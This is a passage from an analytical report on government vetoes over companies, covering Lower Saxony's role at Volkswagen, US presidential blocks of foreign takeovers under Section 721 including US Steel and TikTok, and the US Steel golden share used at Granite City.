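Management therefore kept its figure for job cuts but gave way, at least for a time, on the plants and the group's structure. The board also agreed to limit its approval rights to matters important to the whole group, according to Volkswagen Group's *Supervisory Board approves Future Plan 2030*. That could weaken the alliance between the state and the employees in later disputes. The industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer called the result a ceasefire and not peace, as quoted by Amann, Steitz and Dey in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan*.

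In a speech to the state parliament on 9 September, covered in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Lies sieht VW vor langem und schmerzhaftem Umbau*, Lies interpreted the deal cautiously. He said the board had not approved cutting 50,000 specific jobs. Management had calculated that number from its cost and profit targets, and the partners still had to work out how much of the saving would come from staff. He had earlier said that about half of any job cuts would be in Germany.

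He was much firmer in opposing the separation of the passenger car, commercial vehicle and components divisions. He told parliament that this "would not have been possible with me and the state either", according to Just Auto. A few days earlier, Blume had told investors that he had a mandate to develop a more independent structure for parts of the group and would return to the board with a detailed proposal in about a year. The negotiators had softened the agreement's wording on this point, so both men can claim that it supports them.

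Lower Saxony never cast its 20% of the votes against any of these plans at a shareholder meeting. It seems to have influenced the result by making clear that it would, while management's threat to call such a meeting put pressure on the state. Neither side could be sure of winning in court, so both had a reason to settle.

The truce was already under strain by late November. Lies sharply criticised how Volkswagen's managers were treating the workforce and demanded that they resume a modernisation programme they had halted, according to *Lies kritisiert Umgang der VW-Führung mit Belegschaft* (2026).

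### The premier's speech on diesel emissions

A government with this much influence over a company may also come under the company's influence. The best-known example at Volkswagen involves a speech that Lies's predecessor, Stephan Weil, gave to the state parliament in October 2015. Volkswagen had recently admitted fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and Weil sat on its supervisory board.

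In August 2017 Bild am Sonntag reported that Weil had sent Volkswagen a draft of the speech in advance. A Volkswagen employee told the paper that the company "rewrote and watered down" the text and that "this was no fact check", according to The Star's *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017).

Weil's office confirmed that he had sent the speech to Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and its lawyers before delivering it, according to DW's *Lower Saxony premier says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017). The office denied that he had softened his criticism at the company's request. It said he had shared the speech "to ensure that no legally or factually inaccurate statements were made" while lawsuits were pending in the United States (Fox Business' *German governor defends asking VW to vet speech on automaker*).

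Volkswagen therefore did review the draft in advance, but the claim that it watered the draft down rests on an unnamed employee, and Weil rejected it. He had a plausible reason for consulting the lawyers, since a careless statement by a board member could have hurt Volkswagen in an American court and cost Lower Saxony money as a shareholder. That does not explain why the draft also went to the chief lobbyist, whose job was to promote the company's interests with politicians.

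This episode shows how capture of the veto could begin, although Weil was not deciding whether to block anything. As premier, he had to give parliament an honest account of a fraud at a company that the state partly owned, but as a member of the company's supervisory board, he also had to protect it. He let Volkswagen comment on what he would tell parliament, which was supposed to hold him to account. Its members learned of this only because someone inside the company talked to a newspaper almost two years later.

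The disclosure came when Weil was facing an early election, after a member of his coalition defected to the Christian Democrats. Voters could take the affair into account, and his Social Democrats came first that October.

### Negotiated cuts and slow decisions

Supporters of the arrangement can point out that everyone knows Lies and Hamburg represent the state on the board. Lies had to explain the September agreement to parliament within a week. An opposition party can attack their conduct, as the Christian Democrats did, and voters can remove them. This is more open than a company's private promise to a minister.

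The state's influence has not prevented large job cuts. By August 2026, Volkswagen had signed 37,000 contracts with departing staff under the earlier programmes, mainly for early retirement (McHugh, 2026, *‘Much better than feared outcome’*). The union IG Metall argues that by working with Lower Saxony it stopped management from presenting employees with a finished decision. Even the majority owner, Porsche SE (2026), welcomed the September plan. Negotiation probably made the cuts easier to carry out, since the unions had threatened to step up industrial action if management reopened its commitments on job security.

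But the result of the July vote became public through anonymous sources, and the state government declined to comment. In *Public Power in Private Enterprises*, a master's thesis on Volkswagen and human rights, Hanke (2025) found no public policy document on how Lower Saxony approaches its human rights responsibilities as a shareholder, and called the lack of published policy on its influence a democratic deficit. Hanke wants the state to use its powers more, for example over Volkswagen's business in China, and most investors want it to use them less, but neither can check its decisions against a published standard.

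Investors mainly complain that the structure delays necessary changes. Volkswagen can build over 500,000 more cars a year in Europe than it can sell, and its profit fell by 31% in the first half of 2026. McHugh reports that its shares rose by 6% the day after the September agreement, and that Deutsche Bank's analysts saw the agreement as easing doubts about whether the company could still make hard decisions. The delay in 2026 looks short if measured from the July vote, since the board approved a plan eight weeks later, but management first threatened closures in 2024, and the future of the four plants is still undecided.

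It is hard to say how much of this delay was the state's fault. The employees could have defeated the July plan on their own. Chinese competition and American tariffs also weakened Volkswagen's position after the 2024 deal, so cuts that looked sufficient then might have become too small under any owner. Deutsche Bank's analysts thought the agreement might encourage other German manufacturers to make similar changes, which suggests that companies without a state government on the board had been putting them off too.

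### Emden and Zwickau

The more serious charge is that Lower Saxony puts local jobs and votes ahead of the company's interests. The state has five of Volkswagen's six western German assembly plants and holds an election in 2027. Like the politicians in the Brazilian and French studies, Lies has reason to protect jobs before a vote.

Of the threatened plants, Emden and Hanover are in Lower Saxony, Zwickau is in the eastern state of Saxony, which has no seat on the board, and Neckarsulm is in the south-west. When Blume visited Emden and Zwickau in August, he said Zwickau had set a particularly strong example in lowering its costs, according to More's *Volkswagen CEO, labour boss dig in ahead of key board meeting*. A company that cared only about costs might therefore prefer to keep Zwickau.

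*Saxony eyes €500mn Volkswagen stake to save jobs and win influence* (Hajdari) reports that Saxony's plants were set to bear more of an earlier round of cuts, and that Volkswagen planned to move two important model lines from Zwickau to Wolfsburg. Wolfram Günther, a Green politician in Saxony, concluded that his state should buy 1% of the company for about half a billion euros and claim its own board seat. He evidently believed that a seat protects jobs. However, the works council's power in Wolfsburg could explain these decisions just as well, because it doesn't depend on who governs Lower Saxony.

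The 2026 plans show less favouritism so far. An internal timetable leaked before the September meeting would end car production at Emden and Zwickau in 2031, at Hanover in 2032 and at Neckarsulm in 2034, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *VW’s four German plants gain time, but no certainty*. The board has neither adopted nor ruled out this proposal from management. The agreement treats all four plants alike, and Lies told parliament that the Volkswagen sign should stay on Zwickau as well as on the two plants in his own state.

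Treating Volkswagen's plants equally will be harder when they have to compete for fewer models. The company intends to halve its number of models by 2035, and the concept due in June 2027, an election year, will have to divide them among the plants. If Emden gets a new model and Zwickau does not, the relevant comparison is the cost per car at each plant.

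## US presidents and the power to block foreign acquisitions

A US president needs no shares to stop a foreign company from buying an American one. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign acquisition that threatens national security. By contrast, Lower Saxony can block major decisions at Volkswagen because it owns a fifth of the votes.

Like the EU's screening rules, this power covers foreign purchases, not how a company is run afterwards. But the government can also approve a purchase on conditions, which can include a lasting veto inside the company. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review comment, describes how the government obtained its first golden share this way when Trump cleared Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in June 2025.

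Congress passed Section 721 in 1988 because of a single deal, Fujitsu's attempt to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. The Japanese company gave up in 1987 after fierce opposition from US officials and the chip industry. According to Abdelhady, in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*, opponents complained that the government had no legal power to stop such a purchase. Fairchild already belonged to a French company, so they were objecting to this particular foreign buyer rather than to foreign ownership in general.

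### From notice to decision

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign acquisitions, has nine voting members. They include the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense, State, Commerce and Energy, and the president appoints all of them. Companies usually choose whether to notify the committee of a deal, although some deals involving sensitive technology or foreign governments require it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) sets out the stages that follow a full notice:

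| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review | CFIUS | 45 days |
| Investigation, if needed | CFIUS | 45 days, plus 15 in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Decision, if CFIUS refers the deal | President | 15 days |

During the review, the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat but has no vote. The committee opens an investigation if, for example, it finds a threat that the companies have not dealt with, or if a foreign government would control the buyer. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or refer it to the president.

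The stages add up to at most 120 days, but companies can withdraw a notice with the committee's permission and file it again, which restarts the time limit. In 2025 they withdrew 58 of 207 notices during the investigation stage and refiled most of them.

A company that skips the notice takes a risk, because the committee can review the deal at any time afterwards. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, which makes video equipment, in February 2020, and Trump ordered Suirui to sell it in July 2025.

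Few deals reach the president. In 2025 the committee imposed conditions on 25 notified deals, and companies abandoned seven others because they could not satisfy it or would not accept its terms. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) points out that a company that expects a refusal usually prefers to withdraw, since a presidential order publicly labels it a threat to national security. The committee therefore works mostly by bargaining. At the end of 2025 it had 234 sets of conditions to monitor, and the public sees very little of how it arrived at them.

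### What the president has to show

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018) requires the president to make two findings before blocking a deal. He must find that credible evidence leads him to believe the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", and he must judge that other laws do not give him adequate power to deal with the risk.

Both findings are easier to satisfy than the European Court of Justice's test, which rules out a block if a milder measure would be enough. Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025) treats the finding on other laws as also covering enforceable conditions. But the committee's power to impose conditions comes from Section 721 itself, which the wording of that finding excludes. On a literal reading, a president can therefore block a deal without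 finding that conditions would fail.

The law lists ten factors for the president to consider, such as the domestic production needed for defence, critical technologies and long-term energy supplies. An eleventh lets him add any others he thinks appropriate, "generally or in connection with a specific review or investigation". He can therefore adopt a new criterion for one deal after the companies have announced it, which the European test would not allow.

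Courts may not review the president's findings or his decision to block. Congress gets limited information. If the committee clears a deal after an investigation, it must send congressional leaders a certified report, but it doesn't have to if it has sent the deal to the president. Certain members can ask for a briefing once the case is over. In 2007 a House committee wrote that it expected these determinations to "be objective", but Congress didn't assign anyone to check whether they were.

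### What *Ralls* added

Only one company has won a ruling against such an order. Ralls, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies in Oregon in 2012 to build wind farms, and notified the committee only after completing the purchase. The sites were near a US Navy training facility. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and Ralls sued, arguing that nobody had shown it the evidence.

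In the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), the appeal judges held that the bar on court review did not stop them from hearing a constitutional claim about procedure. Ralls already owned the wind farm companies, so the government could not take them away without due process of law. Before the president decides, the government must do three things for an owner in that position:

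1. Tell it about the official action.
2. Give it access to the unclassified evidence on which the president relies.
3. Let it reply to that evidence.

The government can still withhold classified evidence, which may be the most important evidence. Judges also cannot review whether the president was right about the threat. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, so no court decided what would have happened if Ralls had refuted all the evidence it was allowed to see.

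Wakeman thought the ruling might encourage companies to complete deals before notifying the committee, because the judges relied on Ralls's existing property rights. It is less clear how far the ruling protects a buyer that has signed a contract but not yet paid, which was Nippon Steel's position.

The right to reply is a useful but indirect safeguard against political abuse. It may let the company's lawyers see that the security case is weak, but the president does not have to answer them or publish his reasons.

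### The eleven blocks

According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents had prohibited 11 transactions by August 2026. The orders often contain little more than the standard finding of credible evidence, so most of the grounds below come from White House or Treasury statements from the time.

| Year | President | Target | Buyer | Ground given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | Mamco, aircraft parts | CATIC | Access to restricted aerospace technology |
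| 2012 | Obama | Four Oregon wind farms | Ralls | Sites near a Navy facility |
| 2016 | Obama | Aixtron, chip equipment | Grand Chip | Military uses of its technology |
| 2017 | Trump | Lattice, chips | Canyon Bridge | Chinese state support for the bid; government use of the chips |
| 2018 | Trump | Qualcomm, chips | Broadcom | Weaker US research on mobile networks |
| 2020 | Trump | StayNTouch, hotel software | Shiji | Access to hotel guests' data |
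| 2020* | Trump | Musical.ly, later part of TikTok | ByteDance | Access to users' data |
| 2024 | Biden | Land in Wyoming | MineOne | Crypto-mining equipment near a missile base |
| 2025* | Biden | US Steel | Nippon Steel | Domestic ownership and supply chains |
| 2025 | Trump | Jupiter Systems, video equipment | Suirui | Military and infrastructure use of its products |
| 2026 | Trump | Emcore's chip business | HieFo | Access to chip technology |

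*\* The government ultimately did not enforce the order.*

Nine of the 11 buyers had Chinese owners or backers. The other two were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Nippon Steel, the only buyer from a country that the United States is bound by treaty to defend. Most of the grounds concern something specific, such as a base or a kind of chip.

The government may have to go to court to enforce a president's order. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to make Suirui sell Jupiter Systems, and described the case as the first of its kind in a federal district court, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

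### Biden and US Steel

Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to pay $14.9 billion for Pittsburgh-based US Steel. It offered $55 a share, compared with the $35 that an American rival, Cleveland-Cliffs, had offered four months earlier. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale from the first day and doubted that Nippon Steel would keep jobs at unionised plants.

Pennsylvania was the largest closely contested state in the 2024 presidential election. Trump promised in January 2024 to block the deal, and Biden came out against it in March. The union endorsed Biden for re-election six days later, though it had also supported him in 2020 and would probably have endorsed him anyway. Kamala Harris took the same position on the deal after replacing Biden as the Democratic candidate.

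The committee had not finished its work by September. It then let the companies withdraw and refile their notice, which moved its deadline from the last weeks of the campaign to 23 December. On that day it told Biden that its members could not agree.

Accounts differ on what divided the committee's members. *Biden will decide whether US Steel can be sold to a Japanese* (Boak, Levy and Khalil, 2024) cites a US official who said some agencies doubted the sale created any security risk. According to other reports, including one from VOA, the committee saw a risk that domestic steel production would fall but disagreed over whether Nippon Steel's promises would remove that risk. Both accounts could be accurate if the sceptical agencies accepted the wording of a joint report that described a risk they thought small. Outsiders cannot check this because the report is confidential.

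Sources agree more about which agencies objected. According to Linklaters, press reports named the Trade Representative and later the Secretary of Energy, while the departments of Defense, State, Justice and the Treasury reportedly did not share their objections. So the agencies most directly responsible for military and diplomatic risk were apparently willing to let the deal through.

Biden blocked Nippon Steel's acquisition of US Steel on 3 January 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal and did not describe the evidence. His separate *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States* (2025) argued that steel supplies the country's infrastructure, car industry and defence industry, so large American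 companies had to own most of the country's steelmaking capacity. He also promised that US Steel would remain "American-operated, by American union steelworkers".

The first part is a recognisable security argument, since domestic production for defence is the first factor listed in the law. Union membership has no obvious connection with security. Biden also wrote that the committee had found a risk, but did not mention that its members had not agreed on what to do about it.

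The companies had offered to put US citizens in senior posts, invest $2.7 billion in unionised plants, and avoid layoffs and plant closures during the existing labour agreement. At the end of December, Nippon Steel reportedly also offered the government a veto over cuts in US Steel's production capacity. If the danger was lower production, this addressed it directly, and a European court would probably have asked why the offer was not enough.

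By January, Biden could no longer win votes for himself or Harris by blocking the sale. He was not a candidate, she had lost, and he had 17 days left in office. But he had promised to block it while seeking re-election, and Thompson Hine's *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel* (2025) describes the block as fulfilling that promise. It is therefore more useful to ask whether he would have made the promise in a year without an election.

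Biden had supported unions and domestic manufacturing throughout his career, and may have blocked the acquisition because he sincerely believed that American ownership mattered for its own sake. That would make the block a policy choice, though one based more on industrial policy than on security. But he announced his view nine months before the committee reported, so its work can hardly have formed that view. Given the Defense Department's reported position, it is also less likely that a president who cared only about security would have refused every condition on offer.

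Capture is another possibility, because Cleveland-Cliffs stood to gain if Nippon Steel, its rival bidder, lost. Nippon Steel and US Steel sued Cleveland-Cliffs, its chief executive and the union's president, alleging that they had worked together to stop the sale. The defendants denied it. Nippon Steel and US Steel separately sued the government, arguing that Biden had decided in advance and that the review had been a sham.

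No court ruled on that argument. Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and allowed the purchase in June, on conditions that included the golden share. He could do so partly because Biden's order reserved the power to issue further orders. Trump's decision suggests either that conditions could have dealt with the risk in January, or that he allowed a deal that was still dangerous.

David Plotinsky, a lawyer who once ran the Justice Department's work for the committee, partly defended it in comments quoted by S&P Global. He thought, judging by public reports, that most members had believed the sale should be cleared. If he was right, the officials resisted pressure from a president who had already announced his decision, but they could not stop him from carrying it out.

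### TikTok from 2020 to 2026

ByteDance, a Chinese company, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without notifying the committee, and merged it into TikTok the following year. On 14 August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business within 90 days, out of concern that the Chinese government could access Americans' data. That concern was reasonable, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

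Trump also used the order to bargain. That month he said the US Treasury should receive a substantial part of the sale price because his administration was making the deal possible. Section 721 provides for filing fees and penalties, but not a share of the price. In September he endorsed a plan for the software company Oracle and the retailer Walmart to take a combined 20% of a new company.

The plan lapsed after Trump lost the election. ByteDance had challenged the order in court, and the government extended the deadline twice and then stopped pressing for a sale. Judges had also blocked Trump's separate ban on TikTok, which he had issued under an emergency powers law that, unlike Section 721, does not bar court review. The Biden administration negotiated with TikTok over a plan to keep US data on Oracle's servers, but never accepted it.

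Congress then passed a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well advanced. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

By then Trump had changed his mind. He came out against a ban in March 2024, arguing that it would mainly benefit Facebook. He had recently met Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor whose trading firm, Susquehanna, had a large stake in ByteDance. Trump said they had not discussed TikTok. He joined the app in June, and after winning the election he said he had a warm spot for it because it had helped him with young voters.

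On his first day back in office, Donald Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. That order lasted 75 days, and he issued four more such orders during 2025. The law allowed only one extension, which required a binding sale agreement, and none existed when he began. Neither TikTok nor the companies that carried it wanted to challenge him, and almost nobody else had legal standing to do so.

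ByteDance and a group of investors completed a joint venture on 22 January 2026. Its ownership, as TikTok had described it to staff in December, was:

| Investor | Stake |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a US investment firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

The joint venture, which has a mostly American board, looks after US users' data and decides which posts to remove. It licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on US data, while Oracle stores the data and oversees security. ByteDance keeps the advertising and online shopping businesses. The 2024 law said that a sale must end any cooperation with ByteDance on operating the algorithm, so it is debatable whether a licence complies. But the law left that judgement to the president, and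 Trump had declared in September 2025 that the plan met the requirements.

Several investors had ties to Trump. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a long-standing supporter. In 2025 MGX had invested $2 billion in the exchange Binance, using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Affiliates of Susquehanna, an existing investor, also took part. Trump said that the United States would receive a "tremendous fee" for arranging the deal.

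None of this proves that he chose the buyers in return for favours. Oracle was an obvious candidate because it already stored TikTok's US data, and few investors can put billions into a company at short notice. But there was no public auction or published comparison of bids, so outsiders cannot tell whether a buyer without such ties would have had the same chance.

A White House official said the government would take neither a board seat nor a golden share in TikTok. Trump joked in September that he would make the platform's content "100% MAGA" if he could, and added that everyone would get fair treatment. A president who can approve a platform's owners may be able to influence what it shows without a formal right to do so, if those owners expect to want something else from him.

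### Whether voters can check the president

The best argument for leaving these decisions to a president is that they require judging what a foreign owner might do years from now, on incomplete and partly secret evidence, and judges are badly placed to do that. The appeal judges in *Ralls* said courts have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for such questions. If a deal is wrongly cleared, an enemy could gain sensitive data or technology that no later ruling would recover. The president sees the intelligence, and voters can punish him or his party if he uses the power badly.

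That last step works only if voters know what happened and have an alternative. In the US Steel case they had neither, because the committee's findings were secret and every main candidate had promised to block the deal. Competition between the parties weakened the check, since both wanted the same voters in Pennsylvania. Japanese investors could not vote, and Americans elsewhere who might have paid for a less efficient steel industry had little reason to follow the case, much as Stigler would have predicted.

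In the TikTok case, Congress had set a deadline and limited the president's discretion, with large majorities from both parties. Trump overrode that decision for a year. The democratic argument for letting politicians decide instead of judges does not entitle a president to ignore a law passed by other elected politicians.

Bans on court review do not usually lead to electoral use. Few swing-state voters are likely to have cared who owned StayNTouch or Emcore. The danger is greater when the company is famous or employs many people in a contested state. The two blocks that the government ultimately did not enforce, TikTok in August 2020 and US Steel, were also the two most closely tied to a presidential campaign. That fits the suspicion that their security grounds were weaker than those of the other blocks, or easier to trade away. However, two cases are very few, and both companies had the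 money and public support to keep fighting for years, which the buyer of StayNTouch, a hotel software firm, did not.

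## The US Steel golden share and the Granite City plant

When Trump let Nippon Steel buy US Steel in June 2025, the government received a free share that lets it stop the new owner from closing plants, cutting its investment or moving the head office out of Pittsburgh. Officials first relied on the share three months later, to keep a steelworks running at Granite City in southern Illinois. Accounts differ on whether they used the veto or only threatened to.

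### What US Steel needs permission to do

Trump approved the purchase in an order of 13 June 2025, which US Steel disclosed in a securities filing. That day, a national security agreement took effect between Nippon Steel, its American subsidiary and the US government, represented by the Commerce and Treasury departments. Fortune (2025) reported after the sale closed on 18 June that the companies had not published the agreement. But US Steel had to write the golden share into its charter, which it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so much of what the government can block is public.

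The charter created one share of Class G preferred stock. It has no claim on profits, and the holder cannot transfer it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The fullest list of vetoes comes from a CNBC report on the filing, which Newsio (2025) reposted. Together with the companies' own summary and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, it shows that US Steel needs written consent to:

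- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad
- close, idle or sell a production site before the end of 2035, or Granite City before the end of 2027
- reduce the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- merge, or make a material purchase of a competing American business
- make certain cuts in base pay, and certain decisions about trade, labour and foreign supplies.

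The golden share is permanent, but its vetoes over plants expire. From 2028 US Steel can apparently close Granite City without anyone's approval. That date is earlier than the one for the other plants, which suggests that the negotiators already doubted Granite City would last as long. It also falls ten months before a presidential election, which is odd if the aim was to protect jobs until after the vote.

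This is a prior approval design, and under the charter anything US Steel does without the required consent is "null and void". The published terms set no deadline for the government to answer and list no grounds for refusal.

The holder can also appoint and remove one director. In his letter of November 2025, Trump gave the seat to David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department. The companies had described this director as independent. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a government employee. He keeps the seat only while he remains one, unless Trump directs otherwise.

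The government's director cannot outvote the rest of US Steel's board, but he will probably hear about a planned closure before the workers do. He works for the Commerce Department, as does William Kimmitt, Trump's designee for the consent powers. The department can therefore learn of the company's plans through the director and then decide whether to allow them, unless Trump steps in.

### The clause that names Trump

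According to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh newsroom, the charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time.

Trump loses these powers when he leaves office, and no later president gets them directly. If he left early, the vice president would become president, but the two departments would take over the veto.

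Official descriptions of the arrangement did not mention this. The companies' summary, quoted by the law firm Weil, gives the consent rights to "the President of the United States, or his designee". According to Fortune (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted terms on social media on 14 June under which the president would hold the share. The White House told reporters much the same.

Trump had been vaguer, and perhaps more revealing, when he told reporters on 12 June, "We have a golden share, which I control, or president controls." He said he was "a little concerned" about "whoever the president might be", because the share gave "total control". He may not have wanted a successor to have that control.

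Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to work at CFIUS, told CNBC that the difference was arguably just for appearances, since both departments work for the president. That is largely true if a president is determined to get his way. But while Trump needs only his own signature or Kimmitt's, a later president would have to go through two cabinet secretaries, whose departments have their own lawyers and keep their own files. If he wanted a refusal for a bad reason, someone might object in writing.

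### Granite City in September 2025

The Granite City plant processes slabs of raw steel that US Steel supplies. In early September 2025, the company told the plant's 800 workers that this work would stop in November. It planned to keep paying them, and said it wanted to "optimize" its operations.

Lutnick heard about the plan and called David Burritt, US Steel's chief executive. He told Burritt that he would not allow the work to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal. Lutnick discussed how the veto worked in this case in a CNBC interview on 11 September, so he had probably made the call by then.

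US Steel reversed its decision on Friday 19 September. It said it would supply slabs to the plant "indefinitely" and that "our goal was to maintain flexibility", as reported in AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). Nikki Budzinski, the Democrat who represents the area in Congress, wrote the next day that the company had changed its mind "after we put the pressure on". On Monday the White House announced it had blocked the original decision.

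The simplest explanation is that the government was enforcing a promise. Nippon Steel had accepted a clause that protected this plant by name, and within three months US Steel tried to stop work there. US Steel planned to keep paying everyone at the plant. It may have thought this would get round the clause because the plant would not count as idle, and it may also have wanted to be able to restart quickly.

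The link to national security is weaker. If US Steel meant to process the slabs at other plants, as "optimize" suggests, the country would have made as much raw steel as before. A spare mill could still be useful in a war, but Lutnick did not have to make that argument to anyone outside the company.

Local votes do not explain the intervention well either, since Illinois has supported the Democratic candidate in every presidential election since 1992. Trump had more at stake in the reputation of the deal. A photograph in *US Steel buyout gives Trump a new power* (Butler, 2025) shows him speaking to steelworkers at US Steel's Irvin plant in Pennsylvania on 30 May. A shutdown so soon after the sale would have made his assurances look worthless in other steel towns. He could have wanted to avoid that and also have believed that the country needed the plant.

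Keeping an old mill busy may not be good for steelworkers in the long run. *Trump bossing around U.S. Steel could cost jobs down the line*, a Star Tribune column by Brown, argued for investments that would keep union jobs for decades rather than a few years. Brown joked that if he had a golden share, he would call Burritt and demand a new iron plant in northern Minnesota. The charter gives nobody that power, but an official who can block the closure of one plant can hint that he would allow it if the company built another.

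### Whether anyone used the veto

Fortune reported that Trump "used this power" at Granite City, and the Harvard Law Review comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* also treats the veto as exercised. The White House described a less formal step, saying it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics. Associated Press' *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel's decision to stop processing steel* (2025) reports that Lutnick delivered the message that Trump would use his power.

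The trade press gave another account in November, when Trump appointed Shapiro and Kimmitt. Miller (2025), in *Trump makes golden share appointments to U.S. Steel*, wrote that Trump had now "officially invoked" the share. One could therefore reasonably count either one American golden share veto in 2025 or none.

Threatening to invoke the share is also legally odd. If stopping work counted as idling the plant, US Steel already needed written consent, and Trump could block the plan by doing nothing; otherwise, he had no veto to threaten. US Steel seems not to have asked for consent before Lutnick learned of the plan, so it had probably either decided that the clause did not apply or hoped that nobody would object. US Steel then backed down, which left the meaning of the clause unsettled.

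If US Steel had asked for consent and Trump had refused in writing, there would be a document with a date, a signature and some description of the plan. It might not have given reasons, because the published terms do not require any. But US Steel could then have asked for them, and journalists and members of Congress could have asked why there were none. Lutnick's call produced only second-hand reports of what he told Burritt.

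Those reports do not establish who decided. The charter required consent from Trump or his designee, and Trump did not publish Kimmitt's appointment until November. Lutnick may have been passing on Trump's decision, or he may have called Burritt on his own initiative, confident that Trump would back him. If he acted on his own initiative, a cabinet secretary whom the charter does not mention made the decision.

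A written refusal would also have given US Steel something to challenge. According to the Harvard comment, Section 721's bar on court review does not cover national security agreements, which must resolve the security concern behind them. This leaves only a little room for a lawsuit, because the government defines the concern. A dispute over whether the plant was idle might have been easier to win, since judges routinely interpret contracts and charters without assessing a threat to the country.

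Few parties other than US Steel could have brought such a case. Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary stock, so there are no outside shareholders to complain that the company gave in too easily, and the workers at Granite City had got what they wanted.

US Steel might have had a reasonable chance of resisting. A court can declare a merger void, but it is less clear what a court would do about a mill that has run out of slabs. The Harvard comment considers the government's rights enforceable, but cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman's view, published by the Atlantic Council, that the means of enforcing them are relatively weak. But US Steel will need the government's consent for other decisions until at least 2035. Winning in court over 800 jobs that it was going to pay for anyway would have been worth little if it made officials less helpful the next time.

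### The steelworkers' contract of 2026

The United Steelworkers union opposed both the sale and the golden share. Its leader, David McCall, complained in June 2025 that Trump had assumed "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation", S&P Global reported. The union also said it still did not know important parts of the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025).

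A year later, the union had to negotiate new contracts with both US Steel and Cleveland-Cliffs, the rival that had wanted to buy US Steel. The old contracts, which together covered more than 20,000 workers, were due to expire on 1 September 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections.

US Steel made its first offer on 20 July, a five-year contract with total wage increases of about 18.2%, or between 3% and 4% a year, and no changes to its pension plans (US Steel, 2026). On its bargaining website, *Forging Our Future* (2026), the company also promised every eligible employee $4,000 if the members approved a contract. It told them that Nippon Steel's money was paying for unprecedented investment in their plants.

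The golden share seemed to both help and hinder the union. Labour scholars described both effects in *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law report republished by Portside. Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University noted that US Steel had already promised the government protections against moving jobs abroad, which the union would normally have had to bargain for. Lee Howard Adler of Cornell University thought the same promises would slow the talks, because a company that cannot easily close plants or cut investment in a downturn has to be more careful about the wages it agrees to.

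Velazquez also thought the share's value to the union depended on the president. It would be "significant leverage" under a president who consistently supported unions, but "a wild card" under one who did not. The union could not make Trump block a closure.

The share also did not address the union's main worry about Nippon Steel, that it would move work to non-union plants in the United States. Burritt (2026) told Congress in January that US Steel's Arkansas site was thriving and would expand further. The union's contract covers plants in six states, not including Arkansas. US Steel could therefore put much of its new investment there without breaking its promise to the government about total investment.

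On 31 August both companies agreed to extend the old contracts for 30 days. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *United Steelworkers and U.S. Steel continue bargaining as contract expiration nears* (2026) reported the extension at US Steel. In September Noah argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (2026) that the golden share had put Trump in a difficult position. A president who can veto plant closures cannot easily stay out of a strike at the same company. Backing the union would have raised costs for a foreign investor he had courted, and backing the company would have annoyed steelworkers just before they voted.

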